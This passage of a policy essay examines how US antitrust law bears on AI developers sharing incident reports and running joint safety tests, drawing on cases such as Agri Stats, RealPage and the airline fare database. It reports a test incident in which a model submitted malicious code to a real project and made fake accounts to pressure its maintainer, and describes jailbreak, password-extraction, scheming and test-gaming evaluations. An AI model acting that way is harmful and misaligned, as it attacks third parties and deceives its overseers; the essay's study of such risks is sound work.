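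A lawsuit filed in September 2026 gave those lawyers another reason for caution. In *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, Stan (2026) reports that four consumers accused Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of agreeing to slow AI development, and built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The case is about slowing development, not sharing vulnerabilities, and a complaint alone proves nothing. But the lawsuit shows that private plaintiffs will sue over cooperation that companies defend on safety grounds.

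Most of the people who describe this deterrent have an interest in the outcome. AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, and their complaints about the law support that request. Meserole works for an organization that the developers fund. Schnabel and Crane disclose that they wrote an earlier legislative proposal on the subject and that their institute advised on the bill they recommend. The off-the-record remarks are even weaker evidence, since outsiders can't check them and an employee may not know all of a lawyer's reasons.

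The claim that antitrust law keeps AI developers from sharing information may be true even though it comes from people with a stake in it. Most people who know what company lawyers advise work for the companies, and attorney-client privilege usually keeps the advice private. Evidence from cybersecurity also lends the claim some support. In 2014 the Justice Department and the FTC found that some companies hesitated to share information about cyberattacks because their lawyers had warned them about antitrust law. The agencies thought this fear was largely misplaced, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

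Evan Miller, a lawyer at the firm V&E, thinks AI companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate over an antitrust exemption suggests (Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*). If he is right, the companies are passing up cooperation that is already lawful. Excessive fear of antitrust law or a lack of interest in sharing would explain that.

Antitrust concerns evidently do not stop the largest developers from cooperating when they want to enough. In September 2026 OpenAI's global policy chief, Chris Lehane, said that his company had been engaging with Anthropic and Google for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three have also been planning their own safety standards body,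 without government oversight. Senior executives with lawyers at hand may be able to hold such talks when an individual researcher cannot.

### Other reasons a developer might not share

United had a commercial reason to leave the airlines' joint project, which is a reason for caution about the antitrust explanation. Schnabel and Crane consider antitrust fear a central factor limiting cooperation among AI developers, but accept that competitive pressure and personal rivalries may also limit it. Toner (2026), in testimony to the Senate Judiciary Committee, warned that companies must not use intellectual property as an excuse to withhold information about risks from governments and the public.

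In his written testimony, Meserole also raised legal concerns besides antitrust. He asked for guidance on export controls, which can restrict what a company tells foreigners about sensitive technology, and on when the government might have to publish information companies had voluntarily given it. A developer could reasonably fear that a candid incident report would end up in a newspaper or in an injured customer's lawsuit.

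Each explanation predicts a somewhat different pattern:

| Reason for not sharing | What a developer would hold back | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Antitrust fear | Facts about unreleased models, and plans for a joint response | It gives the government the same facts freely, and shares more with rivals once the law protects it |
| Trade secrets | Training methods and the design of safeguards | It also withholds them from outside testers who don't compete with it |
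| Liability | Incidents that injured someone | It reports near misses but not actual harm |
| Reputation | Embarrassing failures | It shares when reports are anonymous |
| Security | Details that an attacker could use | It shares with a few vetted recipients but not publicly |

A developer that decides alone to publish an account of an incident takes little antitrust risk. If it neither publishes the account nor gives it to competitors, it probably has some reason other than antitrust law. This inference doesn't hold for details that would help an attacker, because a careful company would keep those from the public anyway.

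Changes in the law provide another test of the antitrust explanation. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, which should have made lawyers more cautious, but the Forum's members signed their agreement about three months later. That is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the drafting was already well advanced and the old guidelines didn't address AI specifically. A better test would be whether companies shared more about cyberattacks after Congress protected that kind of sharing in 2015.

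Developers could also ask for permission, as the airlines did. The Justice Department issues business review letters, which state whether it currently intends to challenge a proposed arrangement. Schnabel and Crane object that the process often takes months, which is too slow for an urgent vulnerability. That delay would be acceptable for a permanent reporting system, and a request would have to describe exactly what the companies wanted to exchange, which would be much better evidence than a general complaint about uncertainty.

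The antitrust explanation is most convincing for distillation. The information is mainly about whoever is copying the model, so sharing it reveals few trade secrets and causes little embarrassment, and all the developers want the copying to stop. Privacy concerns and the wish to keep customer lists confidential might still discourage some exchanges, but they would be unlikely to stop the companies from even discussing countermeasures.

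Even where antitrust law allows sharing, a frank incident report can embarrass the company that writes it, expose its technology and help someone sue it. Antitrust protection would therefore probably increase the sharing of information about model copying before it persuaded developers to tell competitors about their own failures.

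## When exchanging incident reports among rivals becomes unlawful

Some precedent supports lawyers who advise AI developers to share cautiously. US companies have violated Section 1 by exchanging information, even without proof that they agreed on a price. Courts sometimes treat the exchange as evidence of a hidden agreement on prices or output. In other cases, the agreement to exchange information is itself the violation. Federal enforcers have rarely challenged an exchange on its own but have shown more interest since 2022, according to a client note from the law firm WilmerHale, *DOJ, States Reach Significant Settlement in Agri Stats Information Sharing Antitrust Litigation* (2026). An incident-reporting system would probably face a claim of the second kind, since its members would have no need to discuss prices.

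### How shared information weakens competition

A price cut is most profitable while competitors don't know about it. Suppose a developer is considering a year-long discount for business customers. The discount would cost it $10 million a month in revenue from existing customers and bring in $15 million a month from new ones, until competitors matched it and won them back. If competitors took ten months to match the discount, the developer would gain $5 million a month for ten months and lose $10 million a month for two, finishing $30 million ahead. If they matched it after one month, the developer would finish $105 million behind. A developer that expects competitors to find out quickly will not cut its prices.

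The companies in this invented example promised nothing about prices, but their agreement to share information still led customers to pay more. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Agri Stats, a data company that served meat processors, calls the condition behind this "market observability," meaning how well firms can see each other's strategic choices. Better observability also helps an existing cartel catch members who cheat, and makes a new cartel easier to run and so more tempting to form.

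Sharing facts about output and costs can do the same harm as sharing prices, because it helps a company predict what its competitors will charge. The Justice Department adds that sharing efficient production methods can help weaker firms improve, but can also discourage investment if everyone can quickly copy an innovation. This second effect is awkward for safety work, where the purpose of sharing is for everyone to copy what works. A developer that must share each new safeguard immediately has less to gain commercially from inventing one, but only if customers choose models partly for their safety.

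Incident reports are more likely to reveal timing than prices. Suppose a report shows that the market leader's next model failed a test and will be three months late. A competitor that had been hurrying to launch a cheaper model may wait and keep selling its old model. It might spend the extra time on testing, which would be good for safety, but customers would go without the cheaper model for three months.

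### From lumber reports to salary surveys

In *American Column & Lumber v. United States* (1921), 365 producers, which made about a third of the country's hardwood, took part in their trade association's "Open Competition Plan." Each sent the association daily reports of its sales and shipments, and monthly reports of its production and stock. The association sent back the details, including prices and buyers' names, and held frequent meetings at which its manager of statistics warned against producing too much. Prices rose steeply in 1919. No producer had promised to charge a particular price, but the Supreme Court still found a violation, observing that genuine competitors do not report "the minutest details of their business" to their rivals.

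Four years later the Court allowed a similar program in *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925). The 22 members made about 70 percent of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring, a far larger share of their market than the hardwood producers had. But their sales figures covered only completed transactions, and the association did not tell members which company had supplied which figure. It also released the statistics to trade journals that nearly all buyers read. The government pointed out that members could arrive at a common price by adding the association's average costs to its table of freight rates, but it did not prove that they had done so.

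*United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969) concerned a much less organized exchange. Eighteen companies shipped about 90 percent of the cardboard boxes made in the Southeast. When one of them wanted to know what a competitor had last charged or quoted a particular customer, it asked, and it expected to answer the same question in return. The companies had no association and no regular reports, and each remained free to set its own prices. The Court nonetheless held the practice unlawful. Boxes made to the same specification were interchangeable and buyers chose on price, so a company that knew a competitor's quote tended to match it instead of undercutting it. The Court said price was "too critical, too sensitive a control" to allow even informal exchanges of this kind.

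That opinion left lawyers unsure whether exchanging prices was unlawful per se. *United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) settled that it was not. Makers of gypsum board had telephoned one another to check the prices they were offering to particular customers. They said they did this to comply with the Robinson-Patman Act, which restricts price discrimination but lets a seller lower its price to meet a competitor's. The Court answered that a seller needs only a good-faith belief about the competitor's price and does not have to call to check it. But it refused to reinstate the companies' criminal convictions, because the trial judge had told the jury to presume intent from the effect on prices. In civil cases, the Court said, judges should look mainly at the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, with exchanges of current prices being the most dangerous.

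In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court applied these principles to pay. Fourteen oil companies, which employed 80 to 90 percent of the industry's workforce, exchanged salary data for their managerial, professional and technical staff with the help of an outside consultant. Roberta Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that they used the data to hold salaries down. According to her complaint, the data included current salaries and future salary budgets, and some averages covered as few as three companies. She also alleged that the companies met to discuss the results, which their employees could not see. The trial court dismissed the complaint, but the appeals court revived it even though the companies had used a consultant and reported averages.

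### What makes an exchange risky

The flooring makers won despite having twice the hardwood producers' market share, so share alone does not explain these results. Concentration still matters because a company with only a few competitors can more easily work out what each is doing and respond. It matters most when the products are interchangeable, as cardboard boxes were. AI models differ more than boxes do, which helps the five developers, but large customers compare the models on price and performance.

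The nature of the information matters at least as much. The Justice Department considers whether it reveals strategic choices, how detailed and recent it is, whether buyers can also see it, and whether the companies trust it. Audits and complete reporting therefore increase the antitrust risk of exchanging commercial facts, although safety researchers would want both from an incident database. Averaging or anonymizing the data reduces this risk but doesn't eliminate it, and the department treats both detail and age as matters of degree.

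### The airlines' fare database

Airlines jointly owned the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which ran a fare database. They sent it their fares, and it distributed them every day to all the airlines and to the computer reservation systems that travel agents used. In December 1992 the Justice Department sued the company and eight airlines: Alaska, American, Continental, Delta, Northwest, TWA, United and USAir. The complaint concerned a few database fields that let the airlines negotiate with one another.

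Each fare could carry a first ticket date, before which nobody could buy it, and a last ticket date, after which it expired. An airline that wanted to raise a fare by $20 could file the higher price with a first ticket date two weeks away. It lost no sales in the meantime, because passengers could still buy at the old price. Its competitors could see the proposed increase and file the same one, file a smaller one or do nothing. The first airline could then let the increase take effect, postpone it to give the others more time, or withdraw it.

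Footnotes and fare codes let airlines bargain in more complicated ways. Suppose one airline discounted a route that mattered to a second airline. The second could respond by discounting a route that mattered to the first, and mark the two fares with the same footnote and last ticket date. The first airline would understand from these markings, which were of little use to passengers, that the second would end its discount if the first ended its own.

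The department alleged that the airlines had agreed in this way to raise fares and drop discounts. It also alleged that how the airlines ran the database was a separate violation of Section 1, because the design made coordination easier than selling tickets required. United and USAir agreed to settle when the department filed the case. The other six airlines and the company agreed to settle in March 1994, and the court approved their settlement that August.

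The settlements barred the airlines from using first ticket dates to announce future fares, and from attaching last ticket dates unless they were advertising the sale to the public. They also banned codes and footnotes that linked fares on different routes or carried messages to competitors. The database kept operating, and airlines continued to file fares that passengers could buy.

For the model clearinghouse, the case shows that a lawful and useful shared system can contain a few unlawful fields. It also limits how far the clearinghouse can rely on *Maple Flooring*, because travel agents' systems received the fares too. Publishing information protects competition only if customers can act on it, and passengers could not act on a fare that was not yet for sale. A developer's announcement that it "plans to hold its next model until June unless others move first" would raise the same problem,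 even on a public web page.

### Coordinating through a middleman

Competitors can also coordinate without speaking to one another. In a hub-and-spoke agreement, each competitor deals with a common middleman, the hub, which may be a supplier, a customer or a data company. The separate deals are the spokes. To prove an agreement among the competitors themselves, a plaintiff must also show a rim, meaning that each competitor took part on the understanding that the others would.

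In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), the manager of two Texas cinema chains sent eight film distributors the same letter, which named all eight as recipients and demanded a minimum ticket price at the cheaper cinemas that later showed their films. The distributors largely complied. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among them, because each knew what the others had received, and a distributor that imposed the terms alone risked losing business. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), a federal appeals court upheld a similar finding against the retailer. Toy makers had limited what they sold to warehouse clubs after the retailer assured each one that rival toy makers were doing the same.

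A clearinghouse does not organize anyone's conduct by forwarding a description of a failure. It would start to look like a hub if it asked members how they planned to respond and shared each answer with the others. Well-meaning members could make that mistake, for instance, by adding a line for "planned product changes" to the reporting form.

### RealPage

RealPage's software recommends rents to landlords. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) on the company, the software drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including signed leases, renewal offers and projected occupancy. The government sued in August 2024 and later added six property managers as defendants. It alleged that the landlords had unlawfully shared the data and had aligned their pricing by agreeing to use the software as RealPage had designed it. Each landlord had signed a separate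 license with RealPage, but the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) on Pinnacle, one of the property managers, says that Pinnacle and the others understood the likely effect.

Courts have been reluctant to treat a shared algorithm as price fixing. In a case that renters brought against RealPage, the judge declined to infer a per se unlawful agreement, partly because landlords rejected as many as 10 to 20 percent of RealPage's recommendations, according to *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* from ITIF, a technology think tank. The renters could still argue that the arrangement failed the rule of reason. In *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), an appeals court rejected a claim against Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software. ICLE notes that the hotel software differed in combining each hotel's own data with publicly posted rates, without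 pooling the hotels' confidential data.

RealPage settled with the federal government in November 2025, and a North Carolina judge approved the settlement in May 2026, according to Law360's *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc*. The software may no longer use competing landlords' confidential data to recommend rents, with narrow exceptions. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. Landlords must also be free to reject a recommendation.

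Two property managers, Willow Bridge and Pinnacle, agreed to proposed settlements in July and September 2026. A group of states told the court that the Justice Department's deal with RealPage did not end their own claims, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In November, Strupp (2026) reported in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* that a federal court had approved nearly $360 million in settlements for renters.

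### Agri Stats

The Agri Stats case is closer to the model clearinghouse, because the company sent reports to its customers and did not set prices. It took data directly from meat processors' accounting systems, audited it, and sent back detailed figures on prices, output and costs. For example, a processor could see that it ranked fifth of six on the price of a particular cut of chicken, and how much more it would earn by charging the national average. Weekly reports contained data 6 to 13 days old. Agri Stats refused to sell any of this to grocery stores, restaurants or farmers.

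The government's expert, the economist Marc Rysman, found that processors were nearly twice as likely to raise a price that Agri Stats ranked low as to cut one it ranked high. In an ordinary market, the two should be about equally likely. Agri Stats stopped reporting on pork and turkey after private plaintiffs sued. Allowing for other influences, Rysman found that pork prices fell by up to 14.7 percent and turkey prices by up to 13.6 percent once the processors stopped taking part. The company denied that its reports had raised prices across the market, and compared them to benchmarking studies that help firms cut costs. The judge refused to decide the case for Agri Stats before trial, but the parties settled in May 2026, so no court weighed Rysman's figures against the company's evidence.

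Under the proposed judgment, Agri Stats must end its sales reports and stop identifying the processors behind its other figures. The remaining data must be at least 45 days old on average, and at least 90 days old if it reflects a decision about production. Agri Stats must also offer nearly all of its reports to meat buyers. The judgment needs the court's approval after a public comment period, which began with the June 5 notice *United States et al. v. Agri Stats, Inc* (Federal Register, 2026). A May 18 court order requires Agri Stats to comply in the meantime.

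The advocacy group Economic Liberties thinks the deal is too weak, partly because Agri Stats can still send consultants to competing processors if it promises they won't advise on prices. In a separate private case, a judge gave final approval in September to Agri Stats' settlement with direct buyers of pork (Vickers 2026, *Agri Stats settlement ends direct purchasers’ US pork price-fixing claims*).

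When the Justice Department announced the settlement, its acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, called it a "significant red flag" when companies share information with close competitors but consider it too sensitive for the wider market. That test is sensible for chicken prices but works badly for security flaws, because a developer may tell four competitors about a new jailbreak and keep it from the public to prevent attackers from using it. Its customers lose no bargaining power by not knowing the exact prompt. The clearinghouse could reduce suspicion by publishing a summary once the members have fixed the flaw.

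### Testing the five developers' reports

The five members of the model clearinghouse need a more definite standard than a list of risk factors. The most specific one that the US government ever offered came from health care. In 1996 the Justice Department and the FTC described exchanges of price and cost data among health-care providers that they would not normally challenge. To qualify for this safety zone, an exchange had to meet four conditions:

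- A third party managed it.
- The data was more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each statistic.
- No provider supplied more than 25 percent of a statistic by weight, and nobody could work out an individual provider's data from the result.

According to ITIF, companies in other industries also came to rely on these conditions. Both agencies withdrew the policy in 2023, a year before they withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. The policy no longer protects anyone, but it remains a useful yardstick. Even when it was in force, an exchange that didn't meet the conditions was not automatically unlawful.

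Suppose the five developers have market shares of 35, 25, 20, 12 and 8 percent. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the usual measure of concentration, is the sum of the squared shares, which here is 1,225 + 625 + 400 + 144 + 64 = 2,458. Under the 2023 federal merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated. A court would therefore have reason to look closely at what the developers exchange.

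An independent nonprofit runs the clearinghouse, so assume that every report meets the third-party condition. The other conditions give these results:

| Report | More than three months old | Five contributors | None above 25 percent | Within the zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average incident rate, counting each member equally, issued after four months | Yes | Yes | Yes, 20 percent each | Yes |
| Total incidents, in proportion to market share, issued after four months | Yes | Yes | No, the largest supplies 35 percent | No |
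| Average for a product that only three members sell, issued after four months | Yes | No | No, 33 percent each | No |
| One member's account of a failure, issued after six months | Yes | No | No, 100 percent | No |
| One member's warning about an attack, issued the next day | No | No | No, 100 percent | No |

Only the first report passes, and it barely does. There are exactly five members, so if one fails to send its figures, the statistic falls outside the zone. The average could also reveal too much in an unusual quarter. If it were zero, every member would know that all the others had reported zero.

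The warning is too recent to meet the three-month rule, and waiting would make it useless. If one developer discovers on October 1 that attackers can bypass a common safeguard, the others need to know that day. Under the rule, they would find out in January, after attackers had had three months to use the method. Even then, the warning would not meet the other conditions, because it comes from a single company.

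Three months is far too long to wait for a warning about an attack, but the three-month age requirement can also be too lenient. The Justice Department notes that data several months old may still describe the current market if companies renew their contracts only once or twice a year. It set the limit for RealPage's training data at 12 months because most leases last about that long. If a developer takes nine months to train and test an AI model, competitors can still learn from its four-month-old plans what it will release next, so sharing those plans could be harmful even though they meet the age requirement.

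The members would do better to judge a warning by its contents. The safety zone covered prices and costs, which a description of an attack need not include. The clearinghouse could remove commercial details from technical warnings and send them immediately, then delay and average only the statistics that might reveal how a member's business is doing.

### Sorting the fields of one report

An incident report can leave out a lot and still be useful, as a real case shows. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* in October and said that no harm had resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model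 attacked just as often after being told that the target was a real, unrelated person.

The Justice Department's proposed settlement with Willow Bridge offers a way to sort such details. The *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) defines competitively sensitive information partly as data that a company could reasonably use to determine "current or future rental supply, demand, or pricing." We can apply the same test to each field of an incident report by asking whether a company could reasonably use it to determine current or future supply, demand, or pricing of AI models. The table lists the fields from lowest risk to highest, and those from the fix onward include invented details that a member's report might contain.

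| Field | Example | What a competitor could learn | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior seen | The model submitted malicious code and made fake accounts | What to look for in its own models | Send immediately |
| Test conditions | Internet access on, cyber safeguards off | How to reproduce the failure | Send immediately to vetted security staff |
| Replay results | Saying the target was a real person did not reduce attacks | Which remedy does not work | Send immediately |
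| Fix applied | A new check before the model creates an account | A safeguard to copy | Send, without plans for the product |
| Model version | An unreleased successor attacks less often | That the successor exists and is ready for testing | Name released models only |
| Training method | The stage of training that probably caused the behavior | How the developer builds its models | Send the general cause and keep the recipe back |
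| Compute | The size and progress of the training run | Costs, and when the next model may be ready | Leave out |
| Customers | The companies that were using the model | Whom to approach with a rival offer | Leave out and tell the customers directly |
| Release date | The new launch date after the fix | When to launch, and how long to keep prices up | Leave out |

The fix described in an incident report can be hard to classify because it may reveal the developer's commercial plans. "We added a check before the model can create an account" describes a safeguard, but "We have switched off web access for free users until March" reveals to competitors what the developer will be selling for the next few months. The clearinghouse could pass on the first sentence and cut the second, unless the developer has already told its customers about the change.

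Training methods don't reveal prices, but developers compete by finding better ones, and a detailed description would let rivals copy a method instead of developing their own. Sometimes the method itself caused the failure. Members then have a safety reason to share more detail, and they should be ready to explain why a general description would not have been enough.

Deleting the release date from a report does not always hide it. Suppose a report says that a failure appeared 60 days into a training run, when the run was 40 percent complete. A competitor can work out that the whole run takes about 150 days and will finish about 90 days after the failure. Somebody therefore has to check what each report would reveal to a competitor about the developer's commercial plans before it goes out, and a lawyer who doesn't know how developers train models could easily miss such a clue.

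## Joint safety evaluations and common test standards

Safety testing of an unreleased model shows the testers directly what the model can do, and clearinghouse members can't remove that information the way they can cut a release date from an incident report. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they avoided this problem by using only models that were already released.

### The 2025 cross-evaluation

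OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models in the summer of 2025, and both published their results in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, the four models then behind ChatGPT. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with those four.

In one test, OpenAI put a password in a model's instructions, told the model to keep it secret, and then tried to trick the model into revealing it, for example by asking for a poem whose first letters would spell the password. The two Claude models and o3 got perfect scores. The Claude models generally resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. On hallucination tests, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 percent of the time, while o3 and o4-mini answered more questions but also made up more answers. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best on tests for scheming, which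 means covertly working against the people in charge.

Anthropic tested models in simulated scenarios involving misuse, sabotage, self-preservation and sycophancy (flattering users or endorsing their mistaken ideas). According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models appeared seriously misaligned. o3 performed best, but OpenAI's other three models were more willing to help with misuse.

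OpenAI and Anthropic's evaluations of each other's models carried little antitrust risk. Each company used its own tests, so they did not have to agree on a common one. OpenAI reached the Claude models through a public interface, so it learned little that a determined customer could not have. The companies' main advantage over customers was that both relaxed some external safeguards that would have interfered with the tests. Both then published their findings, and VentureBeat reported that they hoped the findings would help businesses choose between models.

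### Why the companies tested only released models

The limit matters because some dangers appear long before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, since the behavior arose much earlier in development. Felstead suggests the two companies "potentially" limited themselves to released models because they feared that sharing unreleased ones would attract regulators' attention.

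That may be right, but an unreleased model is also the product a competitor would most like to see. A few days of access would show how good it is, and enough of its outputs could help train a rival model. The two companies also had little commercial trust in each other. Shortly after the tests, Anthropic revoked OpenAI's special access in a dispute over terms of use, according to Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The tests may not have caused the dispute, but it makes an exchange of unreleased models look unlikely even if the law allows it.

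Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let independent evaluators that do not compete with it test early versions of its models before release. Antitrust caution could explain this choice of testers, but so could ordinary commercial secrecy.

In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access to their most capable internal models. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, this included the models' raw chains of thought, the text in which they reason before answering. Antitrust concerns evidently did not stop four competitors from using the same evaluator for unreleased models. They have been much less willing to show such models to each other, but they would have a commercial reason for that even without the Sherman Act. Antitrust caution may have contributed to the limit in the 2025 exercise, but the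 known facts about that exercise can be explained without it.

### What a competitor could learn or influence at each step

Suppose the five members of the model clearinghouse go further than OpenAI and Anthropic did, by submitting unreleased models to common tests that their own employees help run.

Members first have to choose the tests, and a member could bias that choice without cheating. In 2025 OpenAI used a set of multi-step attacks that human testers had developed against particular models and then replayed on others. The attacks were designed against OpenAI's own models, and Claude resisted them better than o3 did. OpenAI warned that the comparison was not exact, because Claude might have weaknesses that these attacks did not test. A member that filled the common test with attacks on its rivals' known weaknesses would get the same kind of advantage. Proposing a test can also reveal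 what a developer's models can do. A developer that suddenly wants to test whether models can run a chemistry laboratory may well have a model that can.

Next, each member gives the testers access. If a member books testing for the second week of March, everyone can tell roughly when its model will be ready. Even if the model is unnamed, its speed is a clue to its size and therefore to its running cost.

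During testing, an engineer from a rival company could slip in coding tasks unrelated to safety or keep the outputs for training. The clearinghouse could prevent most of this by fixing the questions in advance, recording every query and denying members' employees access to other members' models.

Scoring looks technical but can decide who wins. Take two invented models, each facing 100 questions:

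| Model | Declines | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Forthcoming | 10 | 60 | 30 |

Each model is right two-thirds of the time when it answers. If the clearinghouse counts wrong answers, the cautious model does better, with 10 to the other's 30. If it counts right answers, the other model does better, with 60 to the cautious model's 20. The members would therefore be choosing between two commercial strategies when they seemed to be settling a detail of measurement. Grading errors can also affect the comparison. In one of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Claude matched o3 only after researchers accounted for the automatic grader's errors.

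Finally, test results have to be reported, and early news of a rival's failed test is as commercially useful as early news of an incident. Developers can reasonably want some delay before publication. The principles that OpenAI published in September 2026 for outside assessors include time to fix findings first, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. During that time, only the model's developer needs the full result. If the flaw affects other members, the clearinghouse can warn them without revealing whose model had it or how the model scored.

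### How standards became weapons against competitors

A leaked launch date is the same kind of information problem that the meat processors had. A common test raises a different problem, because the companies that set it may use it against a competitor. Three Supreme Court cases show how this can happen.

In the 1950s, Radiant Burners made a ceramic gas burner for heating buildings. The American Gas Association tested burners and put its seal of approval on those that passed. Radiant Burners submitted its product twice and never got the seal. It alleged that its burner was safer and more efficient than some that had passed, that the association used no objective standard, and that competitors influenced the tests. Gas utilities belonging to the association refused to supply gas for burners without the seal, which made the burner unusable rather than just harder to sell. In *Radiant Burners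 v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961), the Court held that these allegations, if true, described a violation of Section 1.

*American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982) concerned a boiler safety code that most states had written into law. The code required a device that cuts off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. McDonnell & Miller dominated sales of these devices until a small company, Hydrolevel, won over an important customer with a version that had a time delay. A McDonnell & Miller vice president was also vice chairman of the subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. He and others at the company met the subcommittee's chairman and planned a letter asking the society whether the code allowed a delay. The society passed the letter to the chairman, who drafted the reply. The reply, sent on the society's letterhead, implied that a device with a delay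 was unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

The society, a nonprofit like the model clearinghouse, argued that it had neither approved the scheme nor gained from it. The Court held it liable, 6–3, because the men had acted with its apparent authority. The Court warned that a standard-setting organization can be "rife with opportunities for anticompetitive activity."

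*Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head* (1988) concerned a 1980 vote by members of the National Fire Protection Association on whether to approve plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires in buildings, in the association's model electrical code. Many governments adopt that code. Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, and other steel interests recruited 230 people, including a sales director's wife, to join the association and vote against the proposal. The steel group paid more than $100,000 in fees and expenses, told the recruits where to sit, and directed their votes with walkie-talkies and hand signals. The proposal lost by 394 to 390.

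The steel companies had broken none of the association's rules. They argued that they were trying to influence the governments that adopt the code, and antitrust law generally exempts lobbying. The Court ruled 7–2 that this defense did not cover the harm the code had caused in the market independently of government adoption, since buyers, insurers and inspectors relied on it. It described a product standard as implicitly "an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products."

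### Procedures that protect a standard

The Court noted in *Allied Tube* that private safety standards can benefit competition when they rest on objective expert judgment and procedures keep interested members from biasing them. It said this is why lower courts mostly apply the rule of reason. Abbott (2026), a former general counsel of the FTC, takes a similar view of AI in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. He thinks common testing methods and incident categories are ordinarily good for competition, and his test is whether members use the process for legitimate technical aims or to "exclude rivals without sound justification."

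In 2004, Congress amended the research-venture statute to give standards bodies some protection. In its findings, Congress described fair procedures as requiring notice to everyone affected, a chance to take part, a balance of interests so that no group dominates, access to essential information, substantial agreement on all material points, and a right to appeal.

Each of the three cases suggests a more specific rule for the model clearinghouse. The clearinghouse should write down what a model must do before anyone tests it. If the model fails, its developer should receive the evidence and a second hearing before different people. Nobody should interpret the standard alone, especially not an employee of a company that sells a competing model. The clearinghouse should also close the list of voters well before a vote and limit how many voters one company can bring. These rules would not make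 a standard lawful if its real purpose was to exclude a competitor, but they would make that purpose harder to carry out and easier to detect.

### A pass mark set by the five members

Suppose the clearinghouse tests how often models refuse to help with a dangerous pathogen. The three largest members, which together have 80 percent of the market, score 99, 98 and 97 percent. The two smallest score 95 and 92, and a developer outside the clearinghouse scores 90. The three largest then vote for a pass mark of 96.

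The companies may have a good reason for the cutoff. A model that refuses 90 percent of dangerous requests lets through ten times as many as one that refuses 99 percent. But the companies would need to explain why the danger becomes unacceptable between 95 and 97 percent, where the cutoff separates them from everyone else. They would also need to show that the score predicts danger outside the test.

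Pathogen refusals can be counted, but Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled ways to measure the risk that a model will escape human control. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment tests that companies report. A pass mark on such a test would be open to Radiant Burners' complaint that the tests followed no objective standard.

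The consequences of failing matter even more than the number. If the members promise not to sell a model that fails, they have agreed to restrict output, as they would by agreeing to delay one. If two of the members also run cloud services, which rent out the computers that other developers need, and refuse to host any model without a pass, they would be in almost the same position as the gas utilities, because an outside developer could have a good model and no way to deliver it.

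Publishing the scores is much safer than requiring members to act on them. A hospital could insist on a score of 99 percent, while a company that sorts invoices might accept 90 percent for a lower price, and a developer outside the clearinghouse could keep selling while it improved. A federal appeals court drew this distinction in *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989). The academy had called a form of eye surgery "experimental," and eight surgeons who performed it sued. The court found no restraint of trade because the academy had only stated an opinion and had not required its members to stop performing the operation or to avoid the surgeons who did.

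Published scores can still mislead, and the members could turn them into a requirement by privately agreeing to deal only with developers above a certain score. Without such an agreement, a developer that dislikes its score can dispute the method or produce a better model. Members who want the law to set a minimum score can ask Congress for one, since antitrust law generally protects genuine requests to the government.

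### Separate contracts with an independent evaluator

The developers could avoid most of these problems if each hired an outside evaluator on its own terms and they never agreed on a test. A contract between a developer and its evaluator is vertical, so it does not by itself create an agreement among competitors. It also helps if the developers do not control the evaluator the way the football teams in *American Needle* controlled their licensing company.

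Anthropic and OpenAI have both started to work this way. In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace in its offices, company equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators see this material and publish their reasoning and conclusions. Anthropic can require some redactions, but *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions.

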